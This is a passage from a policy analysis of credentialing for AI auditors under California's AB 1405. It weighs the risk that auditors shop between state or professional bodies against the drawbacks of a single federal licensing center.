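Credentials create a different problem if several bodies issue them. If Illinois accepted auditors approved by any state, an auditor that failed California's review could apply in a state with an easier one, and a credentialing body that depended on fees would have a reason to make its review easy. TechNet, a technology trade group, told the Assembly committee that Ohio was considering its own framework for verification organizations and that Connecticut was pursuing a pilot program. It was concerned that companies would face conflicting rules, but auditors could also use those differences to seek approval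 where the rules were weakest.

AB 1405 already lets developers in California choose between auditors who answer to different bodies. Licensed accountants can satisfy AB 1405's independence rules by following their own profession's standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. This avoids making accountants follow two sets of rules, but the Board itself warned in 2025 about inconsistent audits and overlapping oversight.

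A single credentialing body would prevent this kind of shopping. The draft federal bill that would require audits twice a year would have one federal center license and discipline auditors. But a single body can favor established firms or lock in methods that later prove poor. If several bodies remain, a regulator could publish how often backchecks contradict the auditors each body has approved, and stop accepting credentials from the bodies with the worst records.
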